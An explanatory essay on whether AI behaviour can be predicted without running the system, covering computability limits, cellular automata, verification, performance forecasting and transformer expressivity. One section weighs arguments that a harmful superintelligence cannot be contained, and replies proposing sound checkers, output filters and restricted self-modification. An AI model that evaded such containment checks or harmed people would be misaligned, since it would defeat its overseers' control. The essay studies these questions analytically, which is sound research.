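# Designing AI systems whose behaviour can be predicted without running them

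## Running a system and deriving what it will do

Developers usually learn what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does in the same way as for any other computer program, by running it on many inputs, recording its outputs and looking for failures. Another way is to work out what the system will do from its rules or the numbers that determine its behaviour, as an engineer can calculate a bridge's breaking load without breaking the bridge. The theory of computation, software verification and research into neural networks all bear on how far AI developers can do this and whether they can design systems that make it easier.

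Simulation means carrying out a system's steps, on the system itself or on a copy, to find out what it does. Sampling, also called Monte Carlo, means running a system on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. Analytic prediction means deriving a fact about a system's behaviour from its description, without running it on each input the fact covers. Analytic prediction also takes computation, sometimes more than a run would, but a single derivation can cover inputs on which the system has never been run.

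The best method depends on what one wants to know. One may want an exact later state, such as the hundredth word of an answer, or a bound, which is a proven limit that the behaviour cannot cross for any input in a stated set, such as a maximum force that a braking controller never exceeds. One may also want an average, such as the share of exam questions a model gets right, or the chance of a rare event, such as a model giving dangerous instructions in one conversation in a million. Sampling works well for averages. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, however complicated the system is, and it produces an estimate, which is expected to be close to the truth but is not guaranteed to be in any single case. Researchers also try to compute such estimates from a network's weights. Rare events are harder to sample, since a thousand random runs will miss a one-in-a-million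 failure 99.9 per cent of the time. Sampling also cannot prove a bound over a set of inputs too large to test in full.

### A rule with a shortcut

A simple example is a system whose state is a whole number from 0 to 15. Each step multiplies the state by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16, which is written x → 5x + 3 (mod 16). Programmers have long used larger rules of this kind to produce numbers that look random. Starting from x = 1, the rule gives 8, then 11 (because 43 leaves a remainder of 11), then 10, then 5. Applying the rule one step at a time is simulation, and simulating a billion steps this way takes a billion applications of the rule.

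Algebra does it faster. Two steps together give 5(5x + 3) + 3 = 25x + 18, which is 9x + 2 after removing multiples of 16. Two of these double steps give 9(9x + 2) + 2 = 81x + 20, which is x + 4, so four steps add 4 to any state. A billion steps make 250 million blocks of four, which add one billion in total. One billion is a multiple of 16, so the state after a billion steps is 1 again. The method does not depend on reaching a rule as simple as x + 4. Any number of steps combines into a single rule of the form ax + b, with only two numbers to store. One can therefore go from one step to two, then to four, and pass a billion after thirty doublings.

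The same algebra answers the other kinds of question. Eight steps add 8, so no state returns to itself after eight steps. Sixteen steps add 16, which brings every state back to itself. Every run therefore visits all sixteen states before it repeats, so the long-run average is 7.5 and the state 0 occurs once in every sixteen steps. The rule also turns odd numbers into even ones and even numbers into odd ones, so a run that starts at 1 never reaches an even number after an even number of steps.

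This works because the combined rule stays as small as the original. Most programs lack that property, and for some processes there may be no way to work out a later state with much less computation than carrying out every step, which is called computational irreducibility.

### A formula that needs too many digits

Even an exact formula may not let us predict a system's later states. The rule x → 4x(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1, is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate. If we write the starting value as x = sin²(πt), with t between 0 and 1, one step of the rule gives 4 sin²(πt) cos²(πt), which equals sin²(2πt) by the double-angle formula. Each step therefore doubles t, which gives a closed form for the state after n steps, sin²(2ⁿπt).

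When t is written in binary, each doubling moves its digits one place to the left. Digits that pass the binary point no longer affect the state, because sin²(πt) doesn't change when t changes by a whole number. After n steps, the first n digits of t have therefore stopped mattering, and forecasting the state to a given accuracy requires about n more binary digits of the starting value than are needed to write the state to that accuracy. Two starting values that differ by one part in a million lead to unrelated states after about twenty steps, and a forecast a billion steps ahead requires about 125 megabytes of digits for the starting value.

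Mathematicians have measured this loss of precision for a wider class of rules. *Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (2010) defines a loss of significance rate, the precision a calculation loses per step in the long run. It gives lower and upper bounds on the rate and relates both to the Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of how fast neighbouring states drift apart. For x → 4x(1 − x) the exponent corresponds to one binary digit per step. The loss also depends on the method of calculation. Suppose we know only that x lies in some interval, and we compute the next interval for the rule x → μx(1 − x) by treating x and 1 − x as if they varied independently. The interval then grows by the factor μ at each step, whatever the system does. With μ = 2.5 every starting value strictly between 0 and 1 settles to 0.6, yet the computed interval keeps widening, so it is a correct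 bound but useless for prediction. *Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval (Extended Abstract)* (2010) points out this mismatch between interval calculations and the real dynamics.

The average is still easy to find. For almost every starting value, the binary digits of t are as evenly mixed as coin tosses, so t spreads evenly over its range. The long-run average of x is therefore exactly 1/2, and x exceeds 0.99 on about 6.4 per cent of steps. We can calculate how often the system will be near the top of its range, even though we can't predict from a rounded starting value where it will be at step 1,000.

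The derivation has to describe the program that actually runs, including its rounding. The statement about averages is true of the ideal rule, but it is false of a program that stores t to 50 binary digits. When that program keeps doubling t and dropping the whole part, t reaches exactly zero after at most 50 steps and stays there.

### Networks, specifications and proofs

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are made of many simple numerical operations. The simplest design is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A common non-linear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a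 non-linear function, all the layers would collapse into a single layer of weighted sums, just as a billion steps of 5x + 3 collapsed into one short rule. The ReLU prevents this collapse, so the network can compute more complicated functions, but the same shortcut can no longer be used to predict its output.

A very small network, with input x and output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), can show what a derivation looks like. If x is negative, both terms are zero, so the output is zero. If x is between 0 and 1, the output equals x. If x is above 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which equals 1. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 1. That claim is a specification, a precise statement of a property that a system is supposed to have. Formal verification means proving, by mathematical or automated reasoning, that a system meets its specification, and the three cases above are such a proof. The proof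 covers infinitely many inputs, which a million test runs could not do. But a proof is only as good as the specification, and nobody has written an adequate one for many things people want from AI, such as a fair summary of a news story.

Most language models use the transformer design. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. In a step called attention, the network computes how much each position should draw on the positions before it and mixes in some of their numbers. An MLP then processes each position separately, and the two steps alternate through many layers. The network then gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer and read it back as input.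 An answer may therefore depend on thousands of passes through the network, each using the result of the one before. Predicting the answer then means predicting the result of applying a rule repeatedly, as with the two toy systems.

### What complete access gives

The builders of an AI system have some advantages over a biologist who studies an animal. They know the exact rules and can read the exact state at any moment. They can make perfect copies and restart them as often as they like. They can also choose a design that is easier to analyse.

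Knowing how a system is wired may not be enough to predict what it will do. Biologists have used electron microscopes to trace the connections in the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons in the hermaphrodite and 385 in the male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes such a wiring diagram as probably necessary, and possibly insufficient, for understanding what a nervous system does. A later review, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, states that one cannot predict from the connection patterns how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

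For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated single neurons in the heads of 113 living worms, one every 30 seconds, and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. They also built a mathematical model from the wiring diagram, with the signs of the connections inferred from gene expression, and simulated the same stimulations. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to show larger real ones, but the match over all pairs was very poor. R² was below zero, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Refitting the strengths and signs of the known connections to the measurements helped, but the match remained poor, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without any wired connection. Responses in mutant worms that lack one main form of this signalling fitted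 the wiring somewhat better.

Randi and colleagues ran their model step by step, so its failure came from the wrong rules rather than from a shortcut. They also had no perfect copies of the worm, since one neuron's response to another varied between trials and between animals, sometimes even in sign. Modellers are still working around the gap in the rules. For example, the simulations in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* leave out the unwired signalling that the measured atlas captures.

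A machine removes all of these obstacles, and Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked what would remain. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, in the nearly identical version used in the Atari game console. An earlier team had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors from microscope images and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three video games and applied standard neuroscience methods to the recorded data.

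The results resembled those of neuroscience but explained very little. Disabling the transistors one at a time made no difference for 1,565 of them, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped just one game for some of the rest. The transistors carry out general operations such as addition, so one that stops only Donkey Kong when disabled is not a Donkey Kong transistor. Other transistors switched in close step with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen but had no direct part in setting it. A statistical method that condenses the activity of all the transistors into a few signals recovered the clock and the memory read-write signal, but did not reveal how the processor handles information.

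This experiment shows only that general statistical tools failed to recover the chip's structure, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. Electrical engineers understand the 6502 because people designed it in layers, from transistors to logic gates to adders and registers, and they know how each part's output depends on its input. Jonas and Kording themselves thought they might have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting up a game. Complete access immediately let them simulate the chip exactly, though too slowly to play the games for any length of time, but it did not give them a shorter account of what the chip does.

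A trained neural network falls between the worm and the chip. As with the chip, its developers have every weight and can repeat or alter any run. But the weights came from training, and nobody has a plan showing which part does what. The remaining advantage, that developers can choose the design, therefore matters most for analytic prediction.

### Forecasting from past performance

A third route is to predict a system's success from its past results, without running it on the new input or reasoning from its rules. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes this approach in general terms. One records where a system has succeeded and failed, along with features of each task, and trains a second model to forecast whether the system will succeed on a new task. The second model predicts whether the output will be successful or safe, but not what the output will be. The paper defends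 this modest aim on the grounds that general-purpose systems have no single specification to verify them against, and that people often want outputs they could not have produced themselves. A system that fails on some inputs can still be useful if its users know which inputs those are.

Systems with the same average performance can differ in how predictable they are. In an imaginary example from the paper, six self-driving cars all have an average performance of 62.5 per cent. The first car's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and the second's on fog. The next two cars are affected by both, and the last two follow no pattern that a simple formula can capture. A passenger who knows the road and the weather can decide sensibly whether to get into one of the first four cars, but has little basis for deciding about the other two.

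The paper defines unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any forecaster from a chosen family can reach with limited computing and data. One measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). If a system succeeds at random 70 per cent of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest possible with the same information. For a deterministic system, some computable forecaster always reaches zero, but finding it may be practically impossible, so the definition must include the limits on computing and data. A system that always fails also has zero unpredictability, so the paper recommends that developers weigh predictability against performance.

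In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) built forecasters of this kind for 15 language models. They wrote guides for scoring questions on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and volume of material, each on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. The language model GPT-4o used these guides to score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its scores agreed well with those of five human raters. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Each forest predicts the model's probability of success on a question from the 18 demand scores and a score for how hard the answer is to guess.

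The scales can explain why a model does well on one test and badly on another that seems to measure the same skill. One small reasoning model answered 90.5 per cent of questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, but only 13.3 per cent on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's ability on the reasoning scales was a little above 4, meaning that it solves about half the questions at that level. Typical GSM8K questions are at level 2 or below, and the hard OlymMATH questions are at level 4 or 5.

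To measure the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues used the AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Pure guessing scores 0.5, and so does quoting the model's average accuracy for every question. The forecasters reached 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks they had never seen, and 0.75 when the researchers held back whole benchmarks. On unseen tasks a language model that they had trained to forecast from the text of the question reached 0.79. The probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average gap between forecast and actual success rates of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. (Microsoft, some of whose researchers took part, speaks in a summary, Microsoft's *ADeLe*, of about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks. That figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on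 familiar tasks, which is not a share of correct forecasts.)

These are good results for a method that needs no access to the model's weights. Still, an AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one success and one failure, the forecaster rates the failure as the likelier success about a quarter of the time. The forecasts also worsened on new benchmarks, mostly for models that use a chain of thought, including small ones. In the preprint of the same paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported drops of 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, against 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attributed the weaker forecasts mainly to training data that covered too few of the possible combinations of demands, and also to a shortage of questions hard enough to defeat the best models. That may be right, but the most capable of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and models have since become much stronger.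 Rare failures are a further problem, which more questions of the same kind would ease only slowly. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will most likely not appear among some 16,000 graded ones, so the forecaster would have no examples of it to learn from.

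## What no general method can predict

A method that derived a system's behaviour from its program would not need past failures to learn from, but no such method can work for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can even determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Later theorems extended his result to almost every other question about what programs compute, and to programs that are certain to finish but take a long time. Some researchers have since argued that these theorems make advanced AI impossible to verify. Whether they do depends on whether verification needs a method that works for every program.

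### The halting problem

A program either halts, meaning it finishes, or runs forever. It can be hard to tell which, even for a program of a few lines. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would halt, because nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

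Suppose there were a predictor, H, that takes any program's text and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would stop on that input. This assumption leads to a contradiction in three steps.

1. Write a program D that takes a program's text as its input and runs H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text.
2. Make D do the opposite of what H reports. If the report is "stops", D enters an endless loop. If the report is "runs for ever", D stops.
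3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops, D loops for ever, and if H reports that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

The proof makes no assumption about how H works, so using a cleverer algorithm, a faster computer or a trained network as the predictor would not help. But the proof only rules out a single method that works for all programs. For any one program and input, the answer is either yes or no, and a one-line program could print the right one. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If a program halts, we can find that out by running it for long enough, but no general method can identify every program that never halts.

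### Rice's theorem and time limits

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, a checker that could determine whether any given program ever prints the word "attack" would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program T stops on input i, we could write a new program that runs T on i with its output hidden and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when T stops on i, so checking it would give the answer. The same proof works for other properties if the new program does something different after running T.

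Rice's theorem applies to what a program computes, not how it is written. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an algorithm can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. Questions with a time limit are also decidable. For example, we can learn whether a program prints "attack" within its first thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps.

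The theorems of Turing and Rice therefore leave open whether every program that does finish can be predicted by a shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, rules this out. Its proof uses a program that contradicts its predictor within a time limit. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes how the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to decisions. Suppose a predictor could always find out, in half of T steps, what any program will answer within T steps. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and gives the opposite answer. That program would finish within T steps, so the prediction would be wrong. A general predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it predicts.

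The time hierarchy theorem states that computers with more time can solve more problems. For example, some problems are solvable in about n² log² n steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in any fixed multiple of n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, use this to show that a universal machine, which can run any program given to it as input, can be sped up by at most a factor of about log² n.

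These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a predictor that is fast on most programs and slow on a few. They also don't show that any particular program lacks a shortcut. The rule x → 5x + 3, for example, has a very good one.

### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram made the bolder claim that many particular processes, including quite simple ones, are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to working out their later states. He developed the idea in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), but as Krumm and Müller point out, the book does not define it exactly.

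Wolfram's best-known examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells, each either live (1) or dead (0). At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. If we start with one live cell, the pattern after n steps is at most 2n + 1 cells wide, so simulating it takes about n² cell updates.

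Zwirn and Delahaye looked for a definition that would fit these examples. Requiring every method to pass through exactly the same states is too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct only the last one, which would avoid the true states without saving any work. Requiring only that no method be faster is too loose, because it leaves out Wolfram's idea that a predictor must follow roughly the same path as the process.

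Their definition starts from the fastest program that writes out every state in turn, and uses its average cost per state as a yardstick. A method follows approximately the same path if, on its way to state n, it produces a record for each earlier state in order, and one fixed program can rebuild each state from its record at a cost that becomes negligible beside the yardstick. A process is irreducible if every method that finds state n for all n follows the path in this sense. (The method has to work for all n because, for a single n, a program could simply print a stored answer.)

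No method can find state n of an irreducible process faster than simulation by more than a constant factor. The proof turns any method that finds state n into a complete simulation by pausing it at each record to rebuild and write out the corresponding state. The pauses add negligible work in total, so if the original method were faster than the fastest complete simulation by more than a constant factor, the new simulation would be too, which is impossible.

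Nobody has proved that Wolfram's main examples meet this definition. Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates include the powers of 2 in decimal, the factorials, the nth prime number, the chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x) with a limited number of digits, and the automata Rule 30 and Rule 110. Most of these seem unlikely to meet it. Repeated squaring with fast multiplication gives 2ⁿ with far less work than doubling n times, and a related method works for factorials. Number theorists can find the nth prime without listing the ones before it. With a fixed number of digits, the chaotic rule has only finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for Rule 30 or Rule 110, but nobody has proved that none exists.

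### Rule 90 and Rule 110

Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. With live as 1 and dead as 0, the rule adds the two neighbours and keeps the remainder after division by 2. Each number in Pascal's triangle is likewise the sum of the two above it, so a single live cell grows into a copy of the triangle in which odd numbers are live and even numbers are dead. After n steps, the cell x places to the right of the start is live exactly when n + x is even and the binomial coefficient C(n, k) is odd, where k = (n + x)/2.

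C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is in a place where n also has a 1, so we don't need to calculate the binomial coefficient, which may be enormous. After five steps, for example, n is 101 in binary. The cell three places to the right has k = 4, which is 100, so it is live, and C(5, 4) is 5. The cell one place to the right has k = 3, which is 011, so it is dead, and C(5, 3) is 10.

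We can find the state of one cell after a billion steps by comparing about thirty binary digits, whereas simulation would take about 10¹⁸ cell updates. A billion has thirteen 1s in binary, so 2¹³ = 8,192 values of k pass the test, and that many cells are live at that step. The shortcut also works from other starting rows. Because the rule only adds, a cell is live if an odd number of the original live cells would each have made it live alone.

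Rule 110 is almost as simple to state. A live cell dies only if both neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life exactly when its right-hand neighbour is live. But the effects of separate live cells no longer add up, so the method for Rule 90 fails. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row. Some questions about its behaviour over unlimited time are therefore undecidable.

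Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 for a given number of steps is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If many processors working together could predict t steps of Rule 110 in a time that grows only like a power of log t, they could speed up every problem in P in the same way, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Rule 90 allows this speed-up, because predicting each cell takes only a comparison of digits. P-completeness is weaker than irreducibility, because it does not exclude a method that predicts Rule 110 in t^1.5 steps instead of t².

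### Coarser descriptions

Even if the only way to find a process's exact state is to run it, some facts about it may be easy to predict. Krumm and Müller give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can calculate from Kepler's laws without following its molecules. In a 2004 paper, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for similarly predictable facts about cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and searched for a new rule that would predict the block values without using the individual cells.

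Rule 146 shows how this works. From most starting rows it produces patterns that look random. A cell is live at the next step exactly when it and its neighbours now read 111, 100 or 001. Divide the row into blocks of three cells, look only at every third step, and call a block solid if all three of its cells are live. Checking the cases shows that three adjacent cells can all be live only if the five cells above them were all live one step earlier. Those five in turn require seven live cells the step before, and those seven require nine. A block is therefore solid after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours are solid now. A run of 100 solid blocks loses one at each end every three steps, so it disappears after 150 steps, whatever the cells around it do.

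Israeli and Goldenfeld found similar block descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. These included Rule 110, so even a universal automaton can have a coarser description that is easier to predict. They found none for the other sixteen, including Rule 30. Many of the 240 were simple to begin with, and a block rule can itself be complicated. A coarser description also omits information. In the Rule 146 example, we learn only which blocks are solid, which is useful only if that is what we want to know. For an AI system, the corresponding question is whether a property people care about, such as never revealing a password, is preserved in some simpler description of the system.

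### Arguments that AI cannot be verified

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. The paper describes a function that decides whether a program R, given data D about the state of the world, will harm humans, and a controller that lets R run only if the answer is no. For any program and input, it is possible to write a new program that first runs the original on that input in isolation and then carries out a procedure that harms humans. The new program harms humans exactly when the original one halts. An algorithm that could decide, for every program, whether it will harm humans would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

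That theorem is correct, but it concerns programs in general. To connect it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate a universal machine, accept every input a universal machine could receive, and have an explicit operation in its language that harms humans. If we ignore its limited memory, an ordinary laptop already meets the first two conditions. Being able to run any program doesn't mean a machine is disposed to run whatever program it is given, and only a machine with that disposition is as unpredictable as programs in general.

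Alfonseca and colleagues also use a demanding definition of containment. A machine is containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A guard that prevented every harmful action but also a few harmless ones would fail this definition, though many people would be content with it. They concede that, at best, one must accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. But the errors need not include approving a harmful program, since a guard can limit its mistakes to rejecting harmless ones.

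They consider restricting the programs but reject the idea. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty, in their view, must be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as input. This may be true, but computability theory does not establish it. People routinely write simple, predictable programs in general-purpose languages.

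Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, goes further and argues that autonomy itself implies undecidability. He calls an agent autonomous if its internal states do not depend only on its immediate input, it generates some of its actions from those states, and it can read from and write to its environment. A heating controller with a clock and a memory of the last hour seems to meet all three conditions. But if the controller and its surroundings have finitely many states, whether they will ever reach a given state is decidable.

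Azadi's proof that autonomous agents are universal computers also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals and that the environment serves as unlimited memory. Azadi then chooses the agent's rules so that it simulates a universal machine. This shows that some autonomous agents can be built to simulate a universal machine, but not that all autonomous agents have undecidable behaviour.

His formal definition of irreducibility has a separate problem. It requires that, for almost all inputs, the shortest program that produces the output from the input be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process is itself a program of fixed length that produces the output from the input. No fixed program whose running time keeps growing can therefore meet the definition. This excludes Rule 110, which Azadi uses as his example of an irreducible process. He also denies that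 AI systems can have genuine agency, and acknowledges that his framework often assumes unlimited resources, so the paper is weak support for any claim about real AI agents. (Some people argue instead that an agent smarter than its observers must be unpredictable to them, which is a different claim.)

### The reply from design

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues soon after their paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that Rice's theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response also proposes that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. People likewise could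 carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

The search for busy beavers shows how much can be done case by case. A busy beaver is a small machine that leaves more symbols on its tape than any other machine of its size that eventually stops. Alfonseca and colleagues use it to illustrate undecidability, because no single algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the record machine with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines had not been proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that the record stands. Its members wrote separate programs for whole families of machines and individual proofs for the hardest ones.

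But CSER is too optimistic in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The Goldbach program has only a few lines. One of the six-state machines behaves like the unsolved Collatz problem, though nobody designed it to. The suggestion about subroutines has also become harder to follow, because many AI agents now routinely write and run programs. CSER itself warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences and be unpredictable in practice.

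A designer who cannot tell whether a program is safe can decline to use it. A checker is sound if every program it accepts has the required property, and complete if it accepts every program that has the property. We can easily make a sound checker that always finishes by having it spend a fixed time searching for a proof that the program has the property, accept the program if it finds one, and reject it otherwise. Some programming tools and operating systems already work roughly this way.

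Any sound checker that always finishes and accepts only programs that stop must reject at least one program that does stop. Suppose a version of the program D runs such a checker on D's own text, loops if the checker accepts it, and stops if the checker rejects it. The checker cannot accept D, because D would then loop and the checker would not be sound. So it rejects D, and D stops. This may not matter much to a designer, since D does nothing useful. The theorems do not establish how many useful programs the checker rejects or whether their authors can rewrite them so that they pass, and these questions are more important.

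Developers can also enforce a property without deciding whether a program already had it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that examines each output of a model and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. If the model always finishes, the combined system meets the standard, but only as well as the filter defines what is acceptable. Melo and colleagues also propose building systems from components that provably have a property, combined in ways that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems whose safety follows from their construction.

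Melo and colleagues put particular weight on systems that always halt. One pass through a neural network always halts, but a language model that writes until it produces an end marker may not, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly may still never halt, so it needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues argue that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but this is true only if the possible inputs are also finite in number. Consider a program that takes a number n and reports whether some other program stops within n steps. It always halts, but deciding whether it reports "yes" for some n would require solving the halting problem. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), therefore overstates the result.

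If the inputs and the memory are both finite, every question about a system's behaviour is decidable in principle. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it receives no further input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^M steps, and if it returns, it repeats for ever. But 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Testing every possible input is also infeasible, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens.

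Gumbau Mezquita argues that these computational demands defeat the appeal to finite machines. He classes checking a fixed finite system as PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows as some power of the input's size. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Proving that a property holds for all possible finite systems is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast.

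The designer can accept this conclusion and give up completeness. The designer also needs a guarantee only for the systems that the AI can turn into, not for all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI that freely rewrites itself could turn into almost anything, and he proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. But this is Rice's theorem applied to changes, so developers can again give up completeness and let the system make only changes that pass a sound checker. Gumbau Mezquita would no longer call such a system general, because he defines general intelligence as including open-ended self-modification. Whether a restricted system could do what people want from a general one is an open question that his theorems do not settle.

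The exponential amount of computation is also a worst case, and a well-chosen structure can avoid it. If the rule x → 5x + 3 uses remainders after division by 2⁶⁴ instead of 16, it has more than 18 quintillion states. That is far too many to list, but 64 doublings are still enough to reach any state in its cycle.

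## Why long reasoning by transformers resists shortcuts

A language model that reasons for 5,000 tokens before answering applies the same fixed rule 5,000 times. If the program always picks the most probable token, or draws its random numbers in advance, the input determines the answer. Whether anyone can compute that answer faster than the model does depends on how much each step relies on the result of the previous one.

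### What a single pass can compute

Steps are serial if each needs the previous one's result. In one pass through a transformer, each layer needs the output of the layer below it, but the computer can process all positions within a layer at the same time. A model with 80 layers therefore goes through 80 rounds of attention and MLP whether the text has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand, though each round takes more computation for the longer text.

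The complexity class TC⁰ describes computations of this shape. It contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length and each gate can test whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought in the same class.

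Circuits in TC⁰ can count, add and multiply. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that these circuits cannot solve some problems that people work through step by step. One is simulating an arbitrary finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state after each. Another is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If the theorists are right, every transformer that answers immediately will fail on some long inputs to these problems, however it is trained.

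### How a chain of thought adds steps

A chain of thought lifts this limit, because every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how to construct, for any Turing machine, a transformer that imitates it, writing one token per step. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, so the transformer keeps no copy of the tape. At each step, attention adds up the past moves to find the machine's position, then finds the latest token that wrote to that position. An MLP applies the machine's rule to the symbol in that token, and the network writes the resulting change as the next token.

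The difficulty is that attention computes averages instead of sums. It therefore represents a position as a fraction whose denominator differs from token to token, so two visits to the same cell produce different values. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with the normalisation step that transformers already contain, which cancels the denominator by rescaling a list of numbers to a standard length.

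The length of the chain determines how much the model gains. If the chain grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the model can solve only problems that need logarithmic memory, which is little more than it could do without a chain. A chain about as long as the input is enough to simulate any finite automaton. If the chain can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

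The construction needs attention that spreads its weight evenly over the positions it selects, a slightly generalised normalisation step, and precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a chain of T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates without growing precision, if the list of numbers at each position grows slowly instead. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge.

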